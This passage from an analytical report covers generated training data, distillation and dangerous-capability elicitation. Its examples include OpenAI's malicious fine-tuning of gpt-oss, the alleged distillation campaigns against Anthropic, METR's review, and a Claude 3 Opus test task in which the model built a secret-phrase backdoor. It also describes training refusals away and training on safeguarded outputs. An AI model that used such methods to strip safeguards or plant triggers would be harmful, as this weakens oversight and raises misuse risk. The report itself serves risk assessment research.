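A developer can start from a correct text and build a task around it, instead of finding a checker for an existing task. For example, a model could take a published method for counting bacteria, remove the sentence about changing the pipette tip, write eight plausible but wrong replacements, and ask which of the nine lettered sentences belongs in the gap. The original sentence is the correct answer, so a program can check the reply by comparing one letter.

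*Golden Goose* (Lu, Acuna and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to build more than 700,000 such questions from mathematics forums, textbooks and programming problems. The questions were added to the training data of a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had almost stopped improving on older data. Its average score on science tests rose by 3.48 percentage points, compared with 0.13 points when training continued on the older data alone.

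They then applied the method to cybersecurity, where they found no open data with checkable answers. They turned web pages into about 180,000 questions and trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on them. After only 100 steps of reinforcement learning, the model's score on three cybersecurity tests rose by 4.44 points. The gain is modest, but it required no new expert-written demonstrations in a field that risk assessors care about.

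GPT-5 did the writing, but the method does not seem to depend on a closed model. *From Unverifiable Domain Text to Cross-Lingual RLVR via Code-Switched Task Synthesis* (2026) built similar nine-option questions with gpt-oss-120b, which anyone can download, and used a program to confirm that each removed passage appeared in the text. The wrong options affect how much a model learns. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) reports that models can write challenging ones for their own training, but that it is hard to predict which models will do this well.

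These questions teach less than full demonstrations might. Choosing the right one of nine options conveys at most log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits, and recognising a missing step is easier than remembering to include it. Lu and colleagues also considered open questions, in which the model would write the missing passage and another model would judge it. They kept the multiple-choice format because they found that models tended to solve the whole problem from scratch instead of filling the gap.

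Working backwards can also produce tasks with longer answers, as with the rubrics Goel and colleagues took from papers or the protocol changes Sivakumar and colleagues collected. Another way is to plant an error in a working protocol and ask the model to find it. OpenAI has done this with errors devised by experts. In each case, the answer is only as reliable as its source. If a forum post contains a mistake, that mistake becomes the official answer, and the checker will reject correct answers.

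The method also needs a source that contains the skill, but some skills may never be written down. For example, a technician may know from experience how long to mash a particular batch of peas. Sivakumar and colleagues found that models did comparatively badly on tasks that required this kind of unwritten knowledge.

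## Training on the outputs of a stronger model

In distillation, a student model trains on the outputs of a stronger teacher model. These outputs can supply some of the judgement and facts that are missing when the student writes its own training data. Developers routinely use distillation to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models.

### Answers, reasoning and scores

The simplest form of distillation is to send the teacher a list of tasks, collect its finished answers and fine-tune the student on them. This requires only being able to query the teacher and save its answers. If the teacher has the warehouse sensor's manual, the student can learn from the teacher's programs to start the count at six, but it sees no example of how to find a starting hour in a manual.

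A reasoning model writes out a long reasoning trace before it answers, in which it tries approaches, checks results and goes back when something fails. A student model that trains on the trace as well as the answer can learn a procedure to use on new tasks. The student's developer therefore needs the full trace, which companies with closed models have reason to hide. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that Anthropic has its models summarise their reasoning, which makes the text less useful for training other models.

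Both methods train the student on text it did not write. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) explains why this causes trouble in long tasks. A student that gets 1 per cent of its steps wrong will complete only 13 per cent of 200-step solutions without a mistake. In the rest, it has to continue from a mistake the teacher would probably not have made, so the teacher's solutions contain few examples of how to recover.

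In on-policy distillation, the student attempts the task itself and the teacher scores every token of the attempt:

score of a token = log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability)

Training makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely. The average score over the student's own text, with the sign reversed, is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, the student treated a puzzle about ice cubes in a hot frying pan as plain arithmetic and did not account for the ice melting. The teacher's scores penalised the phrases that led to this mistake, but not the wrong final answer, which was predictable from what the student had already written.

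These scores contain much more information than a checker's single verdict, because the amount of information grows with the length of the attempt. The teacher also only has to score existing text, which is much faster than writing new text.

The method works badly if the student almost never does the right thing. Suppose the student starts the count at six in one program out of a thousand and the teacher does so in 98 per cent of its programs, and both otherwise start at midnight. On the log-odds scale, training on the teacher's programs pushes the student towards six by about 0.98 on average. Scoring the student's own programs pushes it by only about 0.01, because so few of them start at six. Once the student gets it right one time in ten, the pushes are much closer, at 0.88 and 0.55. Developers therefore usually fine-tune the student on the teacher's solutions first and switch to scoring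 later.

| Form of distillation | What the student trains on | Access to the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Finished answers | The teacher's answers | Sending tasks and saving the replies |
| Reasoning traces | The teacher's working and answers | Replies that include the full working |
| On-policy distillation | Its own attempts, scored token by token | The teacher's probabilities for any text, throughout training |

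Anyone who can run an open-weight teacher can use all three forms. If the teacher is a closed model that returns only text, the student can imitate its answers, and also its reasoning if the developer shows it.

### Distillation against reinforcement learning

The Chinese company DeepSeek compared distillation with reinforcement learning on the same small model. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its researchers fine-tuned several open Qwen and Llama models on 800,000 samples generated with their reasoning model R1. They used only supervised fine-tuning, although they expected that adding reinforcement learning would improve these models further. They also trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model with reinforcement learning alone, for more than 10,000 steps, on mathematics, programming and science problems.

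| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B with reinforcement learning | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B trained on R1's outputs | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| R1, the teacher | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% | 65.9% |

The distilled model did better on every test. On AIME, it scored 83.3 per cent and the other model 60.0, even when each model's answers were chosen by a vote among 64 attempts. The comparison leaves out the cost of making the teacher, a far larger model that had itself been through extensive reinforcement learning. That was a large expense for DeepSeek, but an adversary can avoid it by using a published teacher.

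Smaller models seem to depend even more on a teacher. DeepSeek's early attempts at reinforcement learning with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters did not meaningfully improve their results on AIME. The models wrote longer answers but tended to repeat themselves. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs scored 55.5 per cent. According to the review *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), DeepSeek reports that its distilled models generally did better than smaller models it trained directly with reinforcement learning.

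Reinforcement learning later did work on a different small model, Qwen2-Math-7B, which scored 22.3 per cent on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9 per cent for the ordinary instruction-tuned version. A small model can therefore find some useful reasoning by itself, though much less than it can learn by copying a stronger model. Yue and colleagues similarly found that a distilled model stayed ahead of the same model before distillation, however many attempts both had.

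DeepSeek's researchers also report that students trained on a good teacher's outputs consistently beat students trained directly on human-written data. If so, an assessment that uses expert demonstrations may underestimate what an adversary with a good teacher could achieve. The claim is most plausible in fields like mathematics, where the teacher is strong and its solutions are more detailed than a textbook's. The finding provides little evidence about fields where the best available teacher is worse than an expert.

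### A thousand worked solutions

A student model can improve with far fewer than 800,000 samples. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 questions with reasoning traces and answers from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. The student then solved 15 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems, up from 8, while the teacher solved 18. On graduate-level science questions, the student's score rose from 49.0 to 56.6 per cent. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips.

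The researchers also made the trained model reason for longer by adding the word "Wait" to its working whenever it was about to stop, which often led it to correct a mistake. This raised the AIME score to 56.7 per cent without any more training.

They started with 59,029 questions and had Gemini answer all of them. They discarded faulty entries and every question that either of two Qwen models could already solve, which left 24,496. From these they selected a thousand questions across 50 subject areas, favouring those with long reasoning traces. Training on 1,000 randomly chosen traces gave a score of 36.7 per cent on AIME, and training on all 59,000 gave 53.3. AIME has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points, so it can't show whether the full set was really better than the selected thousand, but the results suggest that the other 58,000 traces added little.

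An automatic grader marked only 53.6 per cent of the selected solutions as correct. The researchers kept the wrong ones because they wanted the student to learn the process of reasoning. This seems to conflict with the results for the password-locked models, which did worse after training on demonstrations that were often wrong. The results may differ because Gemini's errors came at the end of long, serious attempts at very hard problems, whereas the demonstrations in the earlier study came from models that were poor at the tasks. A follow-up version of the training set used traces from DeepSeek-R1, of which 63.0 per cent were correct, and produced a better model. Since the teacher and the share of correct solutions both changed, the improvement could be due to either.

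Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO*, trained a model on only 817 examples. It scored 57.1 per cent on AIME and 94.8 per cent on MATH, compared with 6.5 and 59.2 per cent for earlier fine-tuned models that had used about a hundred times as much data. They selected the problems from tens of millions, first removing those that a small mathematics model could solve in a few attempts, then those that R1 and other reasoning models solved too often. They used official solutions where these existed and added others, so their result is less direct evidence about distillation than *s1*'s.

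Both groups conclude that training brought out an ability that was already in the model. Yang, a co-author of *s1*, describes the ability to reason as latent in the pretrained weights. Ye and colleagues point to the growing amount of mathematics in pretraining data. By their figures, Llama 3 was trained on 3.7 trillion tokens of mathematical reasoning alone, about twice Llama 2's entire pretraining data. They also think the student needs room to write out its working at length, which earlier training sets with short solutions did not encourage.

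The examples may also have reinforced reasoning that the student had already learned from other models, because recent pretraining data can include reasoning traces that those models wrote and users posted online. DeepSeek's researchers chose Qwen2-Math-7B for an extra experiment because of this possibility. It came out in August 2024, before OpenAI released o1, the first of the new reasoning models. A student that has already seen many such traces may need only a few more. An adversary who starts from the same published model gets that benefit too, but the small number of examples would then understate how much machine-written data the skill took in total.

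Solutions from a stronger model can cost far less than solutions from experts. At the $600 per demonstration assumed earlier, experts would charge $600,000 for 1,000 solutions. If the 59,029 traces in *s1* had 10,000 tokens each, generating all of them at $1 per million tokens would have cost about $590. Training used about seven hours of H100 time, or around $32 at the rate Wei and colleagues used for their cybersecurity experiment. However, mathematics is unusually well suited to this method because decades of competitions have produced thousands of hard questions with known answers that anyone can collect.

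### What the teacher's scores add

To test on-policy distillation, Thinking Machines Lab first trained Qwen3-8B-Base on 400,000 problems with solutions written by a larger reasoning model. After this ordinary distillation, the student scored 60 per cent on AIME 2024. The company estimated that reaching 70 per cent the same way would take about two million problems. When the company switched to on-policy distillation, the student reached 70 per cent with about 77,000 problems.

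The computing required fell by a factor of nine if the two million solutions already existed, and by a factor of about 30 if the teacher had to write them. Both factors depend on extrapolating a trend from 400,000 problems to two million. The Qwen3 Technical Report provides a comparison that doesn't rely on that extrapolation. Reinforcement learning raised the model's score from 55.0 to 67.6 per cent in 17,920 hours of chip time, while on-policy distillation raised it from the same starting score to 74.4 per cent in 1,800 hours.

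Thinking Machines Lab measured how much of the computing in reinforcement learning goes into finding a skill. It trained the Qwen base model with reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then used the result as a teacher and distilled it into the original base model. The student matched the teacher in fewer than ten steps, with 50 to 100 times less computing. Most of the computing in reinforcement learning goes into trying approaches that fail, and a student can skip these once a teacher has found one that works.

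In a more extreme version, the student trained on a single calculus problem. It wrote 5,120 attempts, the teacher scored each token, and the student reached roughly the teacher's level on AIME without anyone writing a demonstration. The answer to one problem could hardly have taught it competition mathematics, so the useful information came from the teacher's scores on thousands of different attempts. This teacher was the same model after further training, so the student probably needed only a small change.

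A teacher can also restore abilities that other training has weakened. Thinking Machines Lab trained the finished Qwen3-8B on internal company documents. The model then answered 43 per cent of questions about them correctly, up from 18, but its score for following instructions fell from 85 to 45. When ordinary chat data was mixed in, the scores were 36 and 79 per cent. The company then trained the model on general chat prompts with the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher, and the scores rose to 41 and 83. The teacher restored the ability to follow instructions, but the facts came from the documents, on which it had never been trained. An adversary teaching a model a specialised skill might likewise need both a source of facts and a teacher.

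### Choosing a teacher

On-policy distillation has since become common in industry. Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, cite Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 as examples. They also found that a stronger teacher can fail completely where a weaker one succeeds.

In one experiment, the student was a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. A seven-billion-parameter teacher that DeepSeek had distilled the same way scored much higher but helped the student little. A version of this teacher with additional reinforcement learning helped far more, and the student closed a larger share of the gap between them. Li and colleagues conclude that a larger model trained on the same data as the student may have little new to teach it, because the larger model's higher score partly reflects a better fit to that data.

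In another experiment, the researchers took a 1.5-billion-parameter student that had improved through reinforcement learning and trained it with its own earlier version as the teacher. The student lost all it had gained. When they used the seven-billion-parameter teacher instead, which scored slightly higher than the student, the student fell back to almost exactly the same level. On-policy distillation makes the student resemble the teacher, and whether that improves its answers depends on the pair of models.

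The student and teacher also have to reason in compatible ways. Li and colleagues compared the tokens each model ranked as most likely at every point in the student's text. The overlap rose from 72 to 91 per cent in successful runs but hardly changed in failed ones. Runs that would otherwise have failed succeeded when the researchers first fine-tuned the student on some of the teacher's solutions. Using problems from the teacher's own training also helped, though they had to be mixed with others to keep the student's answers varied.

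Long tasks remain difficult for on-policy distillation. The teacher's scores became less reliable further into the student's text, and instability that began in the late tokens spread back to earlier ones. The best evidence for the method comes from mathematics problems, so the results may not carry over to work that takes hundreds of steps, such as operating a computer.

A stronger teacher may also not be worth its higher price. Suppose a strong model solves a problem in 20 per cent of its attempts, while a weaker one succeeds in 10 per cent but costs a third as much. For the price of one strong attempt, a developer can buy three weak ones, with a 27 per cent chance that at least one is correct. *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better* (2024) argues for comparing teachers in this way, on the same computing budget. The calculation depends on an automatic checker to pick out the correct solutions, and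 it favours the weaker model less if the checker also accepts correct answers reached by faulty reasoning.

If an expert has to check every solution, the cheap teacher loses its advantage. The expert would read an average of ten of its solutions to find a good one, compared with five from the strong teacher. At ten minutes per solution, that takes 100 minutes instead of 50, and the expert's time costs far more than the computing.

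All this makes it harder for assessors to represent an adversary with a single training run. The most capable teacher is a reasonable first choice, but failing with it doesn't show that distillation would fail. Assessors would have to try several teachers, including one from the same family as the target model, and fine-tune on ready-made solutions before using scores.

### Style without substance

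In 2023, distillation looked much less promising. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained open models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output, most of it from conversations that users had posted online. About 70 crowd workers rated roughly 70 per cent of the models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

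On tests with fixed answers, however, the students did no better than the original models at general knowledge, factual questions or programming, and sometimes did worse. They had learned to write confident, well-organised answers in ChatGPT's style, and the crowd workers often lacked the time or knowledge to notice that the content was wrong. More imitation data didn't help, but starting from a larger model did. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that matching ChatGPT on all tasks would take an enormous and far more varied set of its outputs.

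Imitating ChatGPT at one narrow task worked much better in the same study. The researchers started with ten question-and-answer pairs about facts from Wikipedia and had ChatGPT write 6,000 similar ones. A student model trained on these improved greatly at such questions and came close to ChatGPT's accuracy, so ten examples were enough when a teacher model could generate more from them. The 6,000 pairs could cover only a small part of the facts in the test, so much of the improvement probably came from learning to give short, direct answers with knowledge the student already had.

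This result is more consistent with the later successes than the paper's title suggests. The student models in *s1* and *LIMO* also learned one kind of task, and they started from models that had seen far more mathematics than the LLaMA models of 2023. They trained on complete worked solutions, which can transfer a method as well as a style. An adversary usually wants one skill too, so the failure of broad imitation should give an assessor little reassurance.

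The distilled DeepSeek models show that distillation can't fully make up for a model's small size. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9 per cent on AIME, three times GPT-4o's score. On graduate-level science questions, which require more factual knowledge, it scored only 33.8 per cent, not far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options, while GPT-4o scored 49.9 per cent. In programming, it scored 16.9 per cent on LiveCodeBench, compared with 32.9 per cent for GPT-4o, but had a higher rating on problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest site, at 954 to 759. The version with 32 billion parameters, trained on the same data, beat GPT-4o on all of these tests.

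A weak student may also gain nothing from a small set of demonstrations that is enough for a strong one. The 29 R1 solutions that were enough for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model helped the 1.5-billion and 7-billion versions little or not at all. DeepSeek's students of those two sizes did learn from R1, but with 800,000 samples. The number of demonstrations needed depends on the student as much as on the skill, so assessors can't apply a figure from a large target model to a small one, or vice versa.

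Results from mathematics may also not apply to dangerous fields, where facts are scarcer and a teacher model may refuse to help. In one such field, *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) found that training an open model on a stronger model's outputs closed roughly 40 per cent of the gap between the open model and a frontier model.

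### Distillation without permission

Companies that sell access to their models generally forbid customers to train competing models on the outputs. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of doing this with its Claude models in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. It alleged over 13 million exchanges by MiniMax, over 3.4 million by Moonshot AI and over 150,000 by DeepSeek. Anthropic said the companies mainly targeted programming, the use of software tools and multi-step reasoning.

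DeepSeek allegedly also used Claude to grade answers against rubrics, producing rewards for reinforcement learning. If so, a closed model that returns only text can supply rewards as well as training examples. Anthropic also claimed that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), published in September, named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI in addition to the three companies that Anthropic had accused. The three American agencies alleged that the six companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation was the core of their development strategy. The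 agencies also called DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because it leaves out the true cost of data obtained from other companies' models.

China has publicly rejected the allegations and threatened "countermeasures" if the United States uses them as a pretext to contain Chinese AI, Tom's Hardware reports. According to the same article, the South China Morning Post claimed that Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, among other models, to generate early training data for one of its own models. In Fortune, Lichtenberg (2026) placed Anthropic's accusations in a long-running debate over the line between fraud and standard industry practice.

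Outsiders can do little to check the figures. Anthropic based its accusations largely on its own records, with support from industry partners in some cases. It competes with the accused companies and used the findings to argue for export controls on chips, which it already supported. Some details in the agencies' advisory are also puzzling. Its list of models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled to train R1 and V3 includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, months after the original R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3. The advisory's list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI published for anyone to download.

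Even if the figures are accurate, they don't show how much data a particular skill requires, because an exchange is not the same as a training example and the companies wanted to improve general-purpose products. DeepSeek's alleged 150,000 exchanges are less than a fifth of the number of samples it used for its own distilled models, but 150 times the number in *s1*. A provider may notice a campaign of millions of exchanges in its records but could easily mistake a thousand questions for ordinary use.

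The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that American companies subtly alter their models' responses to suspected distillers. This could remove one of the main advantages of a stronger teacher, because distillers could no longer assume that its answers were mostly right. Automatic checks would catch many of the altered answers in mathematics or programming, but in fields without such checks, distillers would again need experts to find them.

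## How published risk assessments have used generated data

In August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of two language models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. Before the release, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous someone else could make the models, because published weights cannot be taken back. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* how they fine-tuned the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, a method they call malicious fine-tuning. In both fields, some of the training data came from a stronger model.

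### The assumed adversary

Wallace and colleagues imagined an adversary who knows machine learning, has good reinforcement learning software, can collect data on harmful skills and has a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. This adversary could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could train it much further. The researchers simulated the adversary using the software that OpenAI uses to train its own reasoning models.

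The description gives a cost for computing but not for data. At the $600 per expert demonstration assumed earlier, $1 million would buy about 1,700 demonstrations and $10 million about 17,000. Wallace and colleagues don't say whether their adversary could afford either number, or how many examples they used themselves.

Their biology data included public question sets on biology, chemistry and laboratory methods, and internal sets, including one on unwritten laboratory knowledge that OpenAI had built with the biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific. The researchers added the web-browsing tasks used to train OpenAI's Deep Research tool, tasks that rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, and laboratory protocols into which another model had inserted errors. For cybersecurity they used 264 capture-the-flag challenges.

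Reinforcement learning was the main method, so gpt-oss wrote most of the solutions it trained on. The datasets supplied the tasks and a basis for judging the answers. An assessment that relies on reinforcement learning therefore uses self-generated data, even if it isn't labeled that way.

### The results

OpenAI measured the outcome against its Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities. In biology, a model reaches the "High" level if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had already judged its closed model o3 to be below that level, so o3 was a useful comparison. OpenAI lists the expert baselines in the gpt-oss model card and the paper.

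| Test | Expert baseline | Fine-tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Long written answers on biological threats | About 20% | Above the baseline |
| Unwritten knowledge, multiple choice | 63% (80th percentile), 80% (consensus) | Between the two |
| ProtocolQA: correcting errors in published protocols | 42% (median), 54% (consensus) | Below both |
| TroubleshootingBench: correcting errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% (80th percentile) | Below the baseline |

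The released model scored zero on the first test because it refused to answer. Training it to comply nearly eliminated refusals, and Wallace and colleagues credit most of the improvement in biology to this training and the browsing tool. Most of the gain therefore came from drawing out abilities the model already had rather than teaching it new ones.

The fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on the paper's test of unwritten knowledge and trailed it on the other three tests. In four further tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, the model did about as well as o3 on average, and three to five points better than the open model DeepSeek R1 with browsing. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival open models, so the comparison probably overstates how dangerous gpt-oss was relative to them.

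The cybersecurity training achieved much less. The score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, to three percentage points below o3's. No model completed an attack on the simulated computer networks without help.

OpenAI released gpt-oss after concluding that even this training had not brought it to the High level in either field. In the abstract of its later conference version, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes the net new harm from the release as "limited".

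### Errors planted by a stronger model

In early experiments, gpt-oss lagged furthest behind experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. Wallace and colleagues therefore had o3 insert errors into protocols from the internet and trained gpt-oss to identify them. Because each task started from a known error, no expert had to supply the answers. In the pea protocol, for example, o3 might have removed the instruction to use a fresh pipette tip, and gpt-oss would have had to find the omission.

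The model still fell short of the experts on both protocol tests. The way experts wrote the questions may explain why. For TroubleshootingBench, scientists with doctorates wrote down protocols they had used themselves and that could not be found online. They introduced an error into a step, often a physical one such as breaking up a tissue sample, and described how the experiment then failed. OpenAI kept 52 of the more than 100 protocols, with three questions on each. Questions in ProtocolQA also give the failed result and ask how to fix the procedure.

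A model that plants an error in a text can record which sentence it changed, but it has no lab results showing what the change does to the plates three days later. It can plant only errors it has knowledge of, and a careful reader can probably spot these on the page. If o3 lacked the knowledge that a certain way of mashing peas ruins the count, it would not have made a training task out of it. o3 scored below the expert baseline on both tests. It could still have worked as a teacher, since planting an error is easier than finding one, but it lacked some of the knowledge the student model needed.

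Wallace and colleagues don't propose this explanation, and their results can't confirm it. They report no run without the planted errors, so the tasks may have helped a lot but not enough. They also didn't train a version on errors planted by experts, so nobody can say how many expert-written tasks would have been as useful as one of o3's. OpenAI evidently could find experts to write such tasks, but it used their work for the test, and training on the same questions would have spoiled the test.

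### Recorded runs that taught nothing

In cybersecurity, the researchers also tried ordinary distillation. They had an internal model, a precursor to o3, attempt the high-school and uncategorised challenges, kept the successful runs and fine-tuned gpt-oss on them. By the standards of the earlier experiments, these runs should have been good training data, since a more advanced model had produced them and they had passed an automatic check.

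The training brought no improvement. The researchers then had gpt-oss reword every message in the runs before training on them, in case the student had trouble imitating another model's writing style. That brought no improvement either.

Rewording addresses only part of the mismatch between student and teacher, because the order of the steps and the decisions behind them presumably remain the teacher's. If the precursor never let a long-running command use up its time, its runs contain no example of recovering from that. On-policy distillation addresses this problem, but Wallace and colleagues do not report trying it.

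OpenAI's assessment explains why training in general did so little for cybersecurity. The original gpt-oss never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Browsing did not help either. Even after training, the model did not browse in 74 per cent of its attempts, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4 per cent. Most failures had little to do with computer security. The model managed its time badly, misused its tools, ignored hints and abandoned promising approaches too early. OpenAI had already trained it extensively in these general skills before the assessment, so a few hundred security exercises were unlikely to add much.

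This is consistent with the different result in the experiment by Wei and colleagues, where an older open model improved after training on 33 of its own successful runs. That model had received less training of this kind and probably had more latent ability to bring out. Task difficulty may also have mattered, because OpenAI reserved the professional challenges for its final tests, and runs from high-school challenges may contain few examples of the difficulties found in professional ones.

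### What a failed attempt is worth

A null result can mean that the data were useless, the training was done badly, the test was too small to detect the gain, or the model had nothing left to learn from that kind of data. An assessor who wants an upper bound has to rule out bad training and too small a test before treating the result as reassuring.

Suppose an assessor thinks there is an even chance that runs from a stronger model could improve the target model substantially. Suppose also that if they could, a single attempt would have a 40 per cent chance of succeeding and showing it. After one failed attempt, the probability that such data could help is

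0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5) = 0.375

so it has fallen only from 50 to about 38 per cent. Three independent failures would reduce it to 18 per cent. But the original and the reworded runs came from the same teacher and the same challenges. If the challenges were too easy, both attempts failed for the same reason, and the second one adds little.

Wallace and colleagues don't say how many runs they used, and they warn that some scores, especially in cybersecurity, have confidence intervals several percentage points wide. None of their additional methods gained more than four points, which is hard to distinguish from chance in such a test. Their result is reasonable evidence that one obvious recipe did not work on this model, but weak evidence that distillation could not work. It also depended on the teacher models available in 2025, and an adversary today could use much stronger ones.

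The researchers also estimated what gpt-oss could do with more attempts. They fitted this curve to its results on the professional challenges:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the chance of success in one attempt, and α accounts for repeated attempts tending to fail in the same way. Attempts are independent when α is 1, but when α is 0.5, a hundred attempts are equivalent to only ten independent ones. By this estimate, gpt-oss would need 367 attempts to solve 75 per cent of the challenges at least once. Wallace and colleagues point out that needing this many attempts might deter someone who wants to attack a live system undetected, but not someone searching published code for weaknesses.

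An adversary with the flags could also use those 367 attempts to produce training data, by running gpt-oss in private and keeping the successful attempts. This data would come from harder challenges than those in OpenAI's distillation experiment, and gpt-oss itself would have generated it.

### Data that a novice could not assemble

In a footnote, Wallace and colleagues say that building some of the biology datasets probably took more expertise than a novice has. They consider this helpful because it makes their result closer to an upper bound on what a novice could gain from the model.

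The argument is sound, as far as it goes, for the result the assessors obtained. If gpt-oss stays below the threshold after training on data that a novice could not have collected, it should also stay below after training on whatever a novice could collect. But if the model had crossed the threshold, the assessors could not have told whether a novice could repeat this or whether it required OpenAI's specialists. They would have needed further runs on smaller and less expert datasets to find how much data and expertise it takes to cross the threshold.

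The reasoning also depends on the novice doing the training. With open weights, a skilled group can fine-tune the model and publish the result, so the novice needs no data. METR (2025), a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, raised such a case in its review of the assessment. A biology start-up might retrain the model heavily for its own research and release the new weights. OpenAI's threat model did not include this case.

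The training data may have been worse than what more capable adversaries could obtain. Wallace and colleagues list the small size and patchy coverage of their training sets among the study's main limitations, and note that experts need to carefully select data on frontier capabilities. Their cybersecurity set had plenty of cryptography but no real, previously unknown vulnerabilities. A dataset beyond a novice's means can still fall short of what a government could produce, so an assessment needs to state which adversary's resources its data represent.

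Another weakness is that neither o3's planted errors nor the model's own attempts could have supplied the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of gpt-oss's original training data. OpenAI had also roughly halved the amount of some biological material in that data. The researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, whose biological data OpenAI had not reduced, and found similar scores in biology. They took this as a hint that adversaries would not gain much quickly by training gpt-oss on more biology, but they did not test it. Elsewhere they concede that restoring the filtered documents might help more than reinforcement learning did.

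### METR's review

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to examine its methods before the release. They saw an early draft of the paper, details of the training data and results from an earlier trial of the method on o4-mini. Together they made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11.

Seventeen of the 22 recommendations came from METR, which published its review in October 2025. OpenAI says it adopted nine of the 17, although the table in METR's review adds up to eight. METR rated six as urgent and considers five of these implemented and one partly addressed.

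METR had noticed that o3 was above the expert baseline on three of OpenAI's four biology tests, but not on ProtocolQA. Whether a model counted as High might therefore depend on ProtocolQA, so one of METR's urgent requests was that OpenAI fine-tune on data more like that test. In response, OpenAI added the protocols with errors inserted by o3.

This makes the generated tasks very important, since the safety finding most plausibly rested on the skill they were meant to teach. If they were poor training data, the assessment may have underestimated gpt-oss where an underestimate would matter most. OpenAI was also advised to drop ProtocolQA from its criteria because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, saying that no other test gave the same signal.

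The terms of the review may have favoured generated data. OpenAI considered only recommendations it could carry out within 14 working days with obtainable data. A model can insert errors into thousands of protocols in that time, whereas hiring biologists to write as many tasks would take far longer.

METR's remaining complaint was that OpenAI has not published the scores at which it would classify a model as High. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds in advance but did not disclose them, and said that it decides by weighing all the evidence together. The baselines are also somewhat unclear, since OpenAI calls 54 per cent on ProtocolQA the experts' consensus score in the model card but the 80th percentile in the paper. An outsider therefore can't work out how much better the training data would have had to be to change the verdict.

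METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the review before publication. METR says this did not change its conclusions, but at OpenAI's request it removed one reference to differences between the draft and the published paper.

### Claude 3 and its predecessor

An earlier assessment used a teacher weaker than the model being tested. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it tested the largest model, Opus, for dangerous skills in biology, cybersecurity and autonomous action. According to Greenblatt and colleagues, Anthropic trained Opus on demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude. They came to doubt this method after their experiments with password-locked models.

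Suppose the earlier Claude solved 20 per cent of a set of tasks and ideal training would have brought Opus to 60 per cent. Training Opus to imitate the earlier model might have brought it to only 35 per cent. An assessor would see that Opus had outperformed the earlier model, which looks like success, and would miss the further 25 percentage points that ideal training would have added.

Anthropic does not mention these demonstrations in its description of the assessment in the Claude 3 model card. It describes several rounds of testing on a version of Opus with fewer refusals. On some experimental tests of biological design, Opus did worse than the older Claude 2.1, which Anthropic took as a sign that its testing had not brought out the model's full abilities. Anthropic also thought that better prompting and fine-tuning might fix some of the failures in cybersecurity. Opus failed at least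 three of the five tasks in autonomous action, and Anthropic found no sign of catastrophic risk overall.

One of those five tasks involved another kind of generated data. Opus had to fine-tune an open model so that a secret phrase would trigger harmful behaviour. It wrote a synthetic dataset and trained a smaller model on it, but could not get the training to run on several chips at once, which the full-sized model required. Even in early 2024, the engineering was harder for Opus than writing the data.

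Two months later, Anthropic's *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) disclosed that the board had received an internal team's own comments on possible under-elicitation of Opus. Anthropic also conceded that there is no clear line between trying very hard to elicit a dangerous skill and training the model to have it. A test with unlimited training data would therefore reveal little about the model itself.

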